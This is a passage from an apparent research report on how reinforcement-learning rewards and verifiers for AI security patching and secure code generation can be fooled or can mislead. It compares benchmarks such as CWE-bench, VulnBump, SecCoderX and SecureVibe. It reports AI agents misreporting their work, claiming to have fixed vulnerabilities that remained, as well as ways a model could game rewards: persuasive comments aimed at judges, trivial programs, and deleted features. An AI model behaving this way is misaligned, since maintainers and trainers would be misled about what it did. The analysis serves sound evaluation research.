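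The figures of 26% and 86% can both be right because they measure different things. The 86% is the share of patches that block the supplied exploit, so it is an upper limit on the share of complete repairs. PatchBench's best agents passed this replay check on over 97% of tasks but solved fewer than 60%. The 86% also covers only about half as many patches as 1Password graded, so the difference between the two percentages is not a rate of false fixes.

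The 26.0% is an average over a particular mix of good and bad instructions, so it would change with the mix. 1Password reports 31% with only correct guidance and 15% with wrong guidance, but these two figures may not measure the same thing. eSecurity Planet's *1Password Finds AI Security Patches Fail More Than Half the Time* gives 15.2% for wrong guidance but 50.4% for no guidance. It would be odd if no guidance worked better than correct guidance, so the 50.4% probably includes repairs that changed the program's behaviour. The results suggest that bad advice does a lot of harm, but they are weaker evidence of how a well-run agent would do on an ordinary flaw.

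The grading is a more basic problem, which Trail of Bits' objections to the prompts do not address. The two models graded their own and each other's patches, and the study averaged their verdicts. According to flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* (2026), a hostile blog post that cites the paper's later sections, these grades matched the researchers' own review only 65.9% of the time.

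The post also describes an error in the graders' reference patch for the Linux flaw known as Copy Fail. The graders used the kernel maintainers' first fix, which contained an off-by-one mistake that the maintainers corrected in the next commit. The researchers later found the same mistake in 248 of the models' patches, of which the graders had caught 24. The study reported that 4.5% of patches, or about 270, introduced new vulnerabilities. Adding the 224 that the graders missed would raise the rate to roughly 8%.

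This error makes the models look better than they were, while the misleading prompts make them look worse. Nobody has worked out the combined effect, so the 26.0% is weak evidence even for these six flaws. The count of 248 is more reliable because the researchers compared the code with the corrected fix instead of asking a model.

In an October update to its article, 1Password acknowledged that its choice of constraints may have limited what the agents could do. It has released all 6,480 patches and the software that tested them. It also asked the AI developers for comment, and Anthropic replied that verification should rely on running the code instead of reading it, with experts making the final decision. 1Password's costs of $2.11 per attempt for ChatGPT and $2.81 for Claude do not include time for expert review.

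## CWE-bench: finding and fixing flaws that nobody has pointed out

The studies of false fixes gave the agent a particular flaw to repair, usually with an input that triggers it. An auditor starts without either and has to search the code, decide what is wrong and repair it, or sometimes conclude that nothing is wrong. That conclusion is very hard to reward, because tests can reveal flaws but cannot show that none remain.

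*AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws* (Mitchell, 2026) reports a study in which the company Echo had three models search the same three open-source projects. After removing duplicates and false alarms, Echo had 121 potential issues. Of these, 100 were found by only one model, 20 by two, and one by all three. If each model misses most of what the others find, a clean result from any one of them is weak evidence that the code is safe, and all three probably missed other flaws.

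Developers can get around this by planting flaws in real code. The verifier can then check against a known answer that the agent doesn't need to be given. DARPA's contest worked this way, but it counted only flaws that could crash a program. CWE-bench also covers many flaws that never cause a crash, such as a login check that the wrong person can pass.

### How CWE-bench works

CWE-bench comes from Collinear AI, a company that builds training environments and evaluations for AI developers. The first version, from September 2026, had 100 tasks. In November, *CWE-bench v2* (Gonzalez, 2026) announced a second version with 250 tasks covering 185 CWE types and eight programming languages. Collinear has published 100 of these tasks and keeps the other 150 private.

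Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues started each task from an open-source project with a known CVE and added new vulnerabilities of a single CWE type. They then wrote exploits for these vulnerabilities and tests of the program's normal behaviour. They accepted a task only if the unrepaired program failed and a reference patch passed. The verifier also had to reject the project's published fix, so that an agent could not succeed by remembering it.

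The agent receives the code and a request to audit it. The request describes the system and its threat model, meaning who might attack it and what they can do. For a file server, the threat model might say that strangers can send any request they like. The agent does not learn the type of weakness, its location or the number of vulnerable places. It has one hour, with no internet access except to its own model, and the verifier then scores whatever state the code is in:

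reward = security check × functionality check

The security check is 1 if every exploit fails, and the functionality check is 1 if the program still behaves normally. The reward is the product of the two, so an agent must pass both to get a reward.

Suppose the file server with the path-traversal flaw has four pieces of code that build a file path from user input, one each for downloads, previews, thumbnails and ZIP archives. An agent that repairs only three gets nothing, because an attacker can still read private files through the fourth. An agent that disables all four features also gets nothing, because the server no longer does its job.

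Agents sometimes fix some vulnerable code paths and miss others. Collinear AI (2026) describes a task from the first version about revoking login tokens, in which three of four leading agents repaired the publicly documented paths but missed a newly planted one, and scored zero. Agents also make this mistake with natural flaws, even when they know what to repair. Mierczuk and colleagues report that models often fixed only some of the vulnerable code paths in their six CVEs.

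### Partial credit

An all-or-nothing reward can leave a model with little to learn from. If an agent has a 50% chance of repairing each of the four places, independently of the others, it will repair all four in only about 6% of attempts. In about 60% of GRPO groups of eight attempts, every attempt would then score 0. Rewarding each repaired place would give most of those groups a range of scores.

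The next table compares CWE-bench's reward with two possible forms of partial credit. The squared version adapts a reward from *RefineRL* (2026), which trains models on programming-contest problems. This version gives less credit for early progress and more for completing the task.

| What the agent does | CWE-bench | Share of places repaired | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
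| Repairs one place | 0 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| Repairs three places | 0 | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| Repairs all four | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Disables all four features | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last row stays at zero only because both versions multiply by the functionality check. Averaging the security and functionality checks instead would give 0.5 both to an agent that did nothing and to one that disabled the features.

Squaring also matters less under GRPO than it appears to in the table. If some attempts in a group repair one place and the rest repair three, the advantages are the same with or without squaring, because GRPO rescales the scores. Squaring changes the advantages only when a group contains at least three different scores.

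The main argument against partial credit is that an attacker needs only one remaining hole. *CVE-Bench*, a separate benchmark of 20 Python vulnerabilities, uses a binary score on the grounds that a 90%-patched vulnerability is still a vulnerability.

Partial credit can also slow learning. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) used GRPO to train a small model to follow two instructions at once. One version of the reward gave 0.5 for each instruction followed, and the other gave 1 only for following both. When one instruction was much easier than the other at the start, the model with partial credit sometimes learned only the easy one, while the model with the all-or-nothing reward could learn both. With partial credit in an audit, a model could easily learn to repair the obvious download code and never look for the thumbnail code.

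Shang and colleagues also found cases in which partial credit worked and the all-or-nothing reward failed, so the result is not a general rule. They cite earlier work showing that starting with partial credit and switching to all-or-nothing later can help when a model almost never succeeds completely.

Even a small reward can shape a model's behavior if it is easy to get. In *Agnostics* (2025), a model learning to program received a reward of 0.2 for code that ran without an error but gave a wrong answer. It often ignored the problem and wrote a program that printed a fixed string such as "0". For a security task, the reward should therefore depend on blocking an exploit that worked on the original code, which an agent cannot do by leaving the code unchanged.

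### Correcting the verifiers

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues used panels of model judges to find verifiers that accepted incomplete repairs or rejected valid ones.

Each judge received a description of the planted flaw, the reference patch and its own copy of a program that an agent had patched. It could read the code, build the program, and run the tests and the verifier. The judge accepted a patch only if it met five conditions:

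- It closes the vulnerability.
- Legitimate uses still work.
- It also blocks variants of the attack.
- It repairs the software instead of manipulating the grading.
- The program builds and runs.

People then reviewed attempts on which the panel and the verifier disagreed. If the verifier had accepted an incomplete repair, the researchers added further attacks. If it had rejected a valid repair, they replaced the faulty check with one that tested behaviour. When the judge was wrong, for instance because it had rejected a repair over something that affected neither security nor functionality, they kept the verifier's verdict. People also checked every task by hand, including whether an agent could infer from the request everything it would be graded on.

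This method works best when the panel and the verifier make different mistakes. If both accept the same false fix, there is no disagreement to prompt a review, and the fix may get through.

The judges do not affect the final score. The programmatic verifier always gives the same result for the same code, whereas Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues cite evidence that model judges can agree with one another and still contradict the results of running the code. Keeping the judges out of the score would also stop a model in training from learning to persuade them. It costs less too, because the developer pays for the judges while building a task and not on every attempt.

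### Results

The researchers tested 11 agents, with four attempts per task. This table shows the top five and the lowest-scoring one:

| Model | Solved in one attempt | Solved within four | Cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.1% | 79.2% | $1.85 |
| Muse Wonder | 66.1% | 78.8% | $2.73 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 65.0% | 77.2% | $3.70 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 64.2% | 72.8% | $3.87 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 57.6% | 73.6% | $0.04 |
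| GLM 5.3 | 42.0% | 63.6% | $0.58 |

The best score on the first version was 47%, but the tasks and models have both changed, so the increase to 67% does not measure progress. The scores may understate what the models can do, because an attempt counts as a failure if the provider's safety filter blocks the task.

Four attempts by DeepSeek's model cost about 16 cents and solve slightly more tasks than four attempts by GPT-6 Astra, which cost over $15. But a maintainer can benefit from four attempts only by working out which patch is right, and outside a benchmark there is no verifier to identify it.

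The most useful tasks for training are those that a model solves on some attempts but not others. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 132 tasks every time, 66 sometimes and 52 never, so GRPO with groups of four would have had a training signal on about a quarter of the tasks. DeepSeek's model had mixed results on 92 tasks and GPT-6 Astra on 44. At this level of ability, an all-or-nothing reward still gives a useful signal, which weakens the case for partial credit.

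The hardest class of weakness was trust boundaries and request handling, where the best agent solved 58.3%. This class includes flaws that let an attacker trick a server into fetching an address the attacker chooses. Authentication and sessions came next, at 59.8%. The best scores were much higher for cryptography and secrets (79.5%) and for supply chain and data integrity (77.8%), though no agent was best in every class.

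Twenty of the tasks remained unsolved after 44 attempts at each. The reference patches show that a solution exists, but a task could still be unsolved because its verifier is too strict. The agents did have different strengths, since the top three together solved 226 tasks and the best one alone solved 198.

### When doing nothing keeps the tests green

CWE-bench gives no reward for leaving a flaw alone. Library upgrades, a simpler kind of security work, show what can happen without that protection. Most programs depend on libraries written by other people, and the usual repair for a flaw in one is to upgrade to a newer version. The upgrade can break a program whose tests would all keep passing if nothing were done.

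*VulnBump* (Pasiunaite, McMorrow and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 307 such upgrades in 43 real projects. Most of the team works at Snyk, which sells a scanner for vulnerable libraries. Unlike in CWE-bench, the agent is told which library has the flaw. An attempt passes only if the project's dependencies install, a new scan no longer finds the targeted vulnerabilities, the project builds, and every test that passed before still passes.

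All three agents used Claude Sonnet 5.5. Two were Claude Code setups, one of which also received Snyk's scan and recommended version. The third was Snyk's repair product, Evo Remediation Agent. The researchers compared them with a script that only installs the recommended version. The row for doing nothing follows from the benchmark's design.

| | Project still works | Targeted flaws gone | Passes everything |
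|---|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Script | 64.2% | 62.2% | 46.9% |
| Claude Code | 93.8% | 63.5% | 59.6% |
| Claude Code with Snyk's scan | 92.8% | 83.7% | 77.5% |
| Evo Remediation Agent | 92.8% | 97.1% | 90.2% |

The three agents look equally good when judged only on whether the project still works. If that were the only basis for reward, about 36% of Claude Code's rewards would go to attempts that left a targeted flaw in place. Training would also favour leaving the code unchanged, since that never breaks anything.

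Pasiunaite and colleagues use "avoidance" to mean leaving a vulnerability in place instead of making a risky upgrade. In one case, Claude Code identified 3.5.15 as the version to install of a component of the Java framework Spring Boot, but chose 2.7.18, which avoided a major change and left vulnerabilities in place. Without Snyk's scan, Claude Code failed 124 times, and in 107 of those cases the first check it failed was the scan for the targeted flaws.

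Caution does not explain all 124 failures. In 64 of them, the agent upgraded to a version that was still vulnerable, often because it did not know which version was safe. Snyk's scan reduced that number to 13, but even with the scan, Claude Code made no lasting upgrade in 12 cases.

In 70 of its 124 failures, the unaided agent also claimed to have fixed vulnerabilities that were still there. Evo Remediation Agent more often failed by breaking the build or the tests, which a maintainer would notice. A pass-or-fail reward gives 0 to both kinds of failure, so it would not teach a model to prefer the visible kind or to report honestly that it had not finished.

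Snyk designed the test that its own product won, and used its own database both to set the tasks and to judge the results. Claude Code alone could not consult that database, so it may have lost points for choosing a version that another database lists as safe. The scoring also ignores new vulnerabilities introduced by an upgrade, which appeared in 62 of Evo Remediation Agent's attempts, 33 of Claude Code's alone and 30 of Claude Code's with the scan. These problems affect the finding about avoidance less, because Claude Code often left flaws in place even when it had Snyk's answer.

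### Planted flaws, natural flaws and training

CWE-bench's security check also covers only the flaws that its designers know about. An agent gets no reward for finding and repairing a real vulnerability that the designers didn't plant, and it may keep its full score even if it introduces a new vulnerability elsewhere.

Planted flaws may also be easier to find than natural ones, which have often survived years of review by maintainers. The projects are public, so a model that has memorised the original code might detect the altered lines. This could happen on the private tasks too, because they also come from public projects. Agents scored about the same on the public and private tasks, which suggests only that they had not memorised the published answers.

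Scores are much lower on a benchmark of natural flaws. *Vulnerability Localization Benchmark* (Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 500 tasks drawn from 290 real projects. In each task, the agent received a project as it stood just before a security fix, with a general description of the type of weakness, and had to name the files that the fix would change. Answers were scored by F1, which combines the share of named files that are correct with the share of correct files that the agent named. A perfect score is 1, and the best model, GPT-5.5, scored 0.229. The comparison does not show how much easier planted flaws are, because GPT-5.5 is older than the leading models on CWE-bench, and the agents could run only 15 commands to read the code and could not run the program.

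CWE-bench's results also don't show what a model would learn from its reward, since Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues only tested finished models. A closer example of training is *Antares* (Vijay, Priyanshu and colleagues, 2026), which taught small models to find natural flaws, first by imitation and then with GRPO. The reward depended mainly on naming the right files. Every project in the reinforcement-learning stage contained a known flaw, and the reward discouraged the model from declaring too early that there was none.

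Training raised the F1 score of the largest Antares model, which has 3 billion parameters, from zero to 0.223, almost as good as GPT-5.5. But Priyanshu and colleagues also tested models on the same projects after the fix, when the right answer was to report nothing. GPT-5.5 reported nothing in 27.9% of these cases, and the Antares model in only 3.4%. Before training, the Antares model reported nothing in 86.3% of cases, although mostly because it could not do the task at all. Training taught it to search for flaws, but also to report something almost every time, even when the flaw had been fixed.

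The benchmark counts all of those reports as false alarms, but some may have been correct, because a project with one flaw repaired can still contain others.

Training on CWE-bench could create the same habit, because every task contains a planted flaw and an unnecessary change doesn't lower the reward if the tests still pass. A developer could add copies of the projects with the reference patch already applied and reward the agent for leaving them unchanged. But that reward would penalise an agent for repairing a real flaw that nobody had planted.

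## SecCoderX and other rewards for writing secure code

CWE-bench can score a repair because its designers planted the flaw and wrote the exploits in advance. When a model writes a new program, nobody knows which flaws it will introduce, so there is no known attack to replay, and there are usually no old tests or reference fix either. A reward for security alone would also teach a model to write as little as possible, because a program that does nothing is safe.

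To reward models for writing secure code, developers have tried having another model read the code, scanning it with a static analyser, and attacking the running program. SecCoderX, published in February 2026, uses a model that reads the code.

### Turning old flaws into new tasks

Wu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model*, built SecCoderX from collections of past flaws such as PrimeVul. These collections contain vulnerable code, its repaired version and its CWE type, but not the request that the programmer was answering, so the researchers used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to invent requests. For each flaw, the model first described five or ten software projects that might need similar code. It then wrote a programming task for such a project, in one of five languages, that was likely to lead a programmer to introduce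 the same type of flaw. The researchers instructed it not to mention the weakness or ask for unsafe code. This process produced about 24,000 tasks covering 24 CWE types.

One task began as a C function that reads a default folder from a server's settings. The function's weakness was link following, in which a program opens a link without checking where it leads. Gemini turned this into a task for a build server, in which a model must write a Python function that takes a user's path, checks that it stays inside the workspace, creates the folder and writes a file there. The task includes a warning about tricks such as `../` but does not mention links. If the model's function checks only for `../`, a user could write outside the workspace through a link.

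### A model that judges the code

Wu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-8B, as a judge instead of using static analysers. Static analysers cover a limited set of weaknesses, run slowly, and often need code that compiles, while many of the tasks require only a single function. They first trained the judge to imitate GPT-4.1's analyses of about 37,000 labelled samples. Each analysis explains what the code does, lists its possible weaknesses and checks each one. They then trained the judge with GRPO, giving a reward of 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one.

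Training on the written analyses raised the judge's average F1 score from 57.7% to 62.6%, while training on the bare labels lowered it to 53.8%. The score reached 67.9% with GRPO and a hint about which CWE type to look for. The hint is always available in SecCoderX because each task targets a known CWE type, but it may make the judge more likely to miss other flaws.

The final judge caught 81% of the vulnerable samples in four test sets, and 59% of the samples it flagged were vulnerable. Wu and colleagues call the judge's signal reliable because it slightly beats GPT-4.1. But such test sets usually pair vulnerable code with its repaired version. If half of the samples were vulnerable, a judge that always answered "vulnerable" would get an F1 score of 66.7%, almost the same as the SecCoderX judge's score. The trained judge would also reject nearly 60% of the safe samples, for a J of only about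 0.2 on Gupta and Joshi's scale. On PrimeVul, J would be close to zero. These tests are hard because a flaw and its repair may differ by only a line or two, so the judge may do better on a model's ordinary mistakes.

### The reward formula

The code-writing model also needs a reason to keep its programs working. Wu and colleagues considered unit tests too expensive to write for so many tasks. They had the untrained model answer each task once and used its answer as the reference. The reward for a new answer is:

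reward = format + verdict + length + verdict × length × (1 + structure)

- **Format** is 1 if the answer is in a code block and 0 otherwise.
- **Verdict** is 2 if the judge considers the code safe and 0 if not.
- **Length** is 1 if the answer is at most 30% shorter or 50% longer than the reference, in lines. It is −0.5 if the answer is between 30% and 50% shorter, and −2 beyond those limits.
- **Structure** is a syntax-tree similarity like SeCuRepair's, from 0 to 1, measured against the reference answer.

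The table applies the formula to five possible answers, with assumed values for structure. All five answers are in a code block, and the judge assesses each one correctly.

| Answer | Verdict | Length | Structure | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The reference, with its flaw | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2.0 |
| Flaw repaired, 10% longer | 2 | 1 | 0.9 | 7.8 |
| Feature with the flaw deleted, 25% shorter | 2 | 1 | 0.75 | 7.5 |
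| Almost empty | 2 | −2 | 0 | −3.0 |
| Flaw repaired, 60% longer | 2 | −2 | 0.9 | −6.6 |

The formula handles empty code well, but deleting a feature scores only 0.3 points less than repairing it. The formula also penalizes some good repairs. A repair that extends a six-line function beyond nine lines scores far below the original flawed code. It even scores below almost empty code, because its similarity to the reference magnifies the penalty for length.

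### What SecCoderX improved

Wu and colleagues trained three small code models using GRPO, with ten attempts per task. They tested the models on CyberSecEval, which scans code for insecure patterns, and CWEval, which runs tests for functionality and security. The last column weights each safe answer by how well it works. All figures are averages of the two benchmarks.

| Model | Safe | Function | Safe and working |
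|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B | 44.0% → 49.0% | 39.4% → 41.8% | 20.0% → 21.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 47.6% → 55.4% | 52.4% → 51.0% | 28.4% → 31.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 47.6% → 54.0% | 57.3% → 56.3% | 32.5% → 35.8% |

The paper's headline gains over the untrained models, 11% to 16% in safety and about 10% in the combined score, are relative increases. They amount to about 5 to 8 and 2 to 3.5 percentage points. SecCoderX still did better than two earlier training methods, SafeCoder and ProSec, which lowered the 7B Qwen model's combined score to about 20% because much of the code it wrote no longer worked. SecCoderX also slightly improved that model's first-attempt scores on ordinary programming problems.

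The evidence is weaker than it looks from the averages. CyberSecEval has no functional tests, so a Gemini model judged whether the code worked. On CWEval alone, the combined score rose by 3.9 points for the 3B Qwen model and 1.4 for the 7B one, and fell by 0.9 for CodeLlama.

The paper's example of an improvement also shows the limits of scanning for patterns. The task was to append a slash to a string in C. The untrained model measured the string, reserved exactly enough memory, and then used `strcpy` and `strcat`, which copy without checking for room. That code was safe in ordinary use, because it overflows only if something else lengthens the string between the measurement and the copy. The trained model avoided this risk by measuring once and copying exactly that many bytes, which is better practice.

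To see what each part of the reward contributed, Wu and colleagues retrained the 7B Qwen model with one part removed at a time. The table shows the change in percentage points compared with the full reward.

| Part removed | Safe | Function | Safe and working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's verdict | −6.0 | +3.4 | −2.6 |
| Length | −5.7 | +0.8 | −2.3 |
| Structure | +2.0 | −5.6 | +0.5 |
| Format | +1.4 | −1.7 | +0.6 |

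Without the judge's verdict, the model wrote safe code about as often as before training, so the verdict helped even though the judge was inaccurate. The structure score kept more of the code working but also seems to have discouraged some security fixes, and the combined score was slightly higher without the structure score. Differences of half a point could easily be chance.

### SecureCodeRL and the analyser that found nothing

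Sijwali and Saha (2026), in *SecureCodeRL*, used tests and a static analyser instead of a judge. They trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on programming-contest problems in Python with this reward:

reward = 0.6 × function + 0.4 × security

The security score comes from Bandit, an analyser that looks for risky Python code. The score is 1 if Bandit finds nothing. The function score gives partial credit because the model almost never passed a test. A program gets 0.2 if it parses, 0.4 if it also runs without an error and 0.6 if it prints anything. The remaining 0.4 depends on the share of tests it passes.

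The evaluation used 20 problems, and Bandit flagged nothing from any version of the model, so the security term was always 0.4. PPO, the training algorithm, compares each reward with a prediction of it, so a constant term soon cancels out and has no effect on training. Bandit may have flagged some programs during training, but probably few. In an earlier comparison of three larger models, between 96% and almost 100% of the programs were clean. Contest problems rarely involve passwords, databases or untrusted files, so a model has few chances to write the flaws that the reward should discourage.

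Partial credit may have helped the model write valid code. The best version wrote programs that parsed on 60% of the problems, up from 45% before reinforcement learning, and it passed at least one test on only one problem. However, two other versions trained with PPO did worse than the starting model, at 15% and 25%. Sijwali and Saha call the study a pilot and say it still needs a comparison with and without the security term.

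The reported rewards also don't fit the formula. If 60% of the programs parse and all are clean, the formula gives an average reward of at least 0.47, but the paper reports 0.41. The evaluation seems to have left out the partial credit.

### SRCode's rewards for individual tokens

A function's security may depend on a single comparison, but GRPO gives that comparison no more credit than the rest of the attempt. In *Learning to Generate Secure Code via Token-Level Rewards*, Quan, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to reward the important tokens directly. Their system, SRCode, uses a large teacher model to read each answer and list the tokens that make it secure, such as those in a bounds check. Each of these tokens earns a bonus of 0.2.

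If the teacher finds a vulnerability, SRCode divides a penalty equally among all the tokens. Quan and colleagues chose this asymmetry because many flaws are omissions, such as a missing check, and can't be traced to a particular token. A separate reward model also scores the answer, and PPO combines these signals into an advantage for each token.

The bonus appears to be much stronger than the penalty. The maximum penalty is also 0.2, but the formula divides it by the length of the answer. In a 200-token function, a severe flaw would subtract 0.001 per token, or 0.2 in total, while ten secure tokens would add 2.0. A model could gain more by adding unnecessary checks than by removing the flaw. As written, the formula also rewards a listed token wherever it appears, even if it is a repeat.

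The reported results are nevertheless good. These are the shares of CWEval's C and C++ tasks for which versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B wrote code that was both working and secure:

| Training | Working and secure |
|---|---|
| None | 28.9% |
| Imitation | 32.7% |
| Imitation, then PPO without token rewards | 30.8% |
| Imitation, then PPO with token rewards | 38.5% |

Ordinary PPO made the imitation-trained model slightly worse, while token rewards made it better. The percentages are all multiples of 1/52, which suggests 52 tasks, so the model solved about four more tasks with token rewards. The full method also raised the result on the Python tasks from 45.0% to 54.2%, although the reinforcement learning concentrated on C and C++.

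One example shows what the finer reward may have changed. A function had to read a number from a string, use it as an index and return −1 if the number was invalid. The SRCode model returned −1 as required, while the model trained with ordinary PPO checked the number but shut down the program when the check failed. Shutting down prevents the illegal memory access, but an attacker could take the service offline by sending an invalid number.

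### How a model could game these rewards

An analyser may find no flaws in code that it cannot parse. This happened in SecureCodeRL, where one version wrote programs that parsed on only 15% of the problems, but all of its output counted as secure. Under SecureCodeRL's formula, unparseable text scores 0.4 out of 1. A program that only prints "0" scores 0.76, even if it fails every test. CWE-bench avoids this problem by giving no credit for security unless the program also works.

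SecCoderX's judge and SRCode's teacher both read the code as text, so a comment such as "the caller has already checked the length" might lead them to accept a missing check. CVE-Factory's first judge similarly accepted agents' excuses for mock-ups. A developer could remove comments before judging, but a function name such as `validated_copy` might have the same effect.

A model could also drop the feature that is hard to secure. SecCoderX's length and structure scores prevent it from deleting nearly everything, but deleting a quarter of the program lowers its reward only slightly. Neither score measures whether the remaining code runs.

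None of the three papers reports a deliberate attempt to fool the reward. Wu and colleagues designed the length score partly to stop empty answers, and testing the reward without it showed that the score was useful, but they did not test whether comments could influence the judge. Quan and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on the teacher's knowledge of security, which is a different problem from a model learning to exploit the teacher's mistakes.

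The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes precautions for training on coding tasks in general. A judge examines submissions that have passed the tests and sets the reward to zero if it finds cheating. Other checks look for nearly identical patches that received different grades. A similar check for secure coding could show whether a judge changes its verdict when only a comment changes.

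### Rewards from running exploits

Another way to judge whether code is secure is to attack it rather than read it. *BaxBench* (Vero, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) made this possible for new programs by specifying the interface in advance. In each task, the model writes the server side of a web application that must answer a specified set of requests. The tests and exploits send requests to the finished program, so they work regardless of how the model wrote it. BaxBench has 392 tasks, covering 28 applications in each of 14 programming frameworks.

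A path traversal exploit, for example, can hide a random string in a private file and try to retrieve it through the application, as in a capture-the-flag exercise. As in CWE-bench, a solution must pass the functional tests and resist every exploit, and the exploits cover only the attacks their designers thought of.

Security experts wrote BaxBench's exploits by hand, which took about three hours per application. *AutoBaxBuilder* (von Arx, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write the specification, tests and exploits. The system keeps an exploit only if it succeeds against a vulnerable version of a program and fails against a secure one. A new application costs less than $4 and takes under two hours, plus 15 minutes of human checking. The resulting benchmark, AutoBaxBench, adds 40 applications, or 560 tasks.

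Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *SecureVibe*, used such tasks for training. Their reward is 1 for code that passes both the functional and the security tests, 0.5 for code that passes only the functional tests, and −0.5 for code that fails both. An answer with no usable patch scores lower still. They trained Qwen 3.5 35B first by imitation and then with GRPO, and tested it on AutoBaxBench tasks held back from training:

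| Training | Working | Working and secure | Secure share of working code |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.7% | 18.5% | 55% |
| Imitation | 47.7% | 32.2% | 68% |
| Imitation, then GRPO | 51.0% | 33.9% | 67% |

Most of the improvement came from imitation. GRPO helped the model write more working programs, but those programs were no more likely to be secure than the working programs it wrote before. One reason may be the partial credit for code that works but is insecure. If four of eight attempts work but are insecure and the other four fail, the insecure ones get an advantage of +1. So on a task where the model never writes secure code, this reward trains it to write insecure code that works.

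The imitation data included 95 examples of planning for security and 110 of writing security tests. The model trained on this data wrote secure, working code on 32.2% of the tasks, compared with 24.1% for a model trained on a set of about the same size without those examples. Wang and colleagues had noticed that the model rarely considered security once its code worked, and the examples seem to have helped.

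They also gave a copy of the model hints about the likely flaw, and trained the original model, which saw no hints, to match the copy's predictions token by token. This worked better than GRPO on tasks that involve adding a feature to an existing project, where GRPO had less to learn from because only about 15% of attempts earned the full reward.

### How often frontier models write insecure code

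Leading models score far higher for function than for security. In spring 2026, GPT-5.5 running in the code editor Cursor had the best security score on the *Agent Security League*, a ranking of coding agents by the security company Endor Labs. It scored 24.0% for security and 84.9% for function. Claude Opus 4.8 in the same editor scored 20.7% and 75.4%.

According to *AI coding models make working code, not secure code* (Lagonsin, 2026), a study by Ilya Kabanov found a similar gap. Four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, wrote working code for 83% to 95% of 200 tasks, up from 44% to 61% for the previous generation. But only 24% to 36% of the four models' answers both worked and avoided the flaw that the task was designed to test. Checkmarx, which sells security tools, paid for the study but said it did not design the tests or influence the conclusions.

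The tasks were chosen to elicit mistakes, so these percentages do not mean that three quarters of all AI-written code is insecure. SusVibes, the benchmark introduced in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025), contains only features that a human developer once wrote insecurely and later had to repair, so the original developers would score zero on it. Its task descriptions leave out the security concern, since people who ask an agent for a feature often don't know about it. Solutions to some of these tasks are public, so Wang and colleagues had to block their agents from fetching the original patches.

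Models write insecure code partly because they overlook the security requirements. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026) reports BaxBench runs in which the model received relevant security requirements from a database. Its code was about as secure as when the prompt contained a reminder written to match the benchmark's exploits. No ordinary user could provide such a reminder.

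Newer models do somewhat better on a simpler test by the security company Veracode, which checks for four types of flaw. Vonk (2026), in *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy*, reports that the average pass rate of 18 models rose from 56% in the previous edition to 62% in October 2026. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol shared first place with 73%. Nearly all of the improvement was in one type of flaw, which by elimination was log injection, where an attacker forges entries in a program's records. Models avoided SQL injection, which inserts commands into a database query, on 84% of the relevant tasks. They avoided cross-site scripting, which runs an attacker's code in another visitor's browser, on only 18%.

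## Proofs and memory-safe languages as the check

A developer can ask for code that is secure by construction, where a compiler or proof checker rules out a whole class of flaws for every input, instead of searching finished code for them. A reward for avoiding that class is then exact and takes little computing time. The verifier must still check separately that the program does its job.

### What Rust's compiler guarantees

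Memory errors account for up to 70% of serious vulnerabilities, according to *IDEAS for TRACTOR* (Arvinte and Cornelius, 2026). Rust, which is about as fast as C, prevents them mainly through ownership rules. Every piece of memory has one owner, and the program frees it when the owner goes out of scope. Other code can borrow the memory, but the compiler rejects any program in which a borrowed reference might outlive the owner. These rules prevent a program from using memory after freeing it, or freeing it twice.

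The compiler can't know the length of every input in advance, so it also adds bounds checks that operate while the program runs. In Rust, the eight-byte buffer from the start of this report might look like this:

```rust
let mut buffer = [0u8; 8];
buffer[..input.len()].copy_from_slice(input);
```

If the input is "elephants", which has nine letters, the program stops at the second line instead of overwriting neighbouring memory. An attacker could still use such an input to shut down a service, but not to corrupt its memory.

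Some low-level work breaks these rules, so Rust has `unsafe` blocks, where programmers can follow raw pointers or call C functions but must ensure memory safety themselves. A mistake in one block can corrupt memory that the rest of the program uses, so the full guarantee holds only if neither the program nor its libraries contain unsafe code. The line `#![forbid(unsafe_code)]` makes the compiler refuse to build a module that contains any.

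A verifier could reward a model whenever the code builds with that line in place. The model could also earn that reward by writing an empty function, so projects that move old code to Rust also have to check that the new program behaves like the old one.

### TRACTOR's translations from C

DARPA's TRACTOR programme, short for Translating All C to Rust, aims to automatically translate old C code into Rust of the quality a skilled developer would write. MIT Lincoln Laboratory evaluates the participating teams. In *TRACTOR Benchmark for Evaluating C to Rust Translators*, Okhravi, Ogden and colleagues (2026) explain that a translation must match the C program's output, error messages and return code on a set of test inputs. For some tests, it must also make the same changes to files. They call this an empirical standard and do not claim that it proves equivalence.

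One measure of safety counts the operations, such as following a raw pointer, that need an unsafe block. This count can mislead, because a library that C programs will call needs some unsafe code at its boundary. One team produced a safe function along with an unsafe wrapper for C callers. The wrapper was supposed to call the safe function but instead contained a complete second implementation.

Inputs that trigger memory errors are the hardest to score. In C, reading past the end of an array is undefined behaviour, meaning the standard doesn't prescribe a result. In principle, Okhravi and colleagues want a translation to reproduce whatever the compiled C program does, but a secure translation has to behave differently on these inputs. For now, they exclude inputs with known undefined behaviour from the automatic score. The tests therefore cover ordinary use, and the main evidence about malicious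 inputs is the compiler's guarantee.

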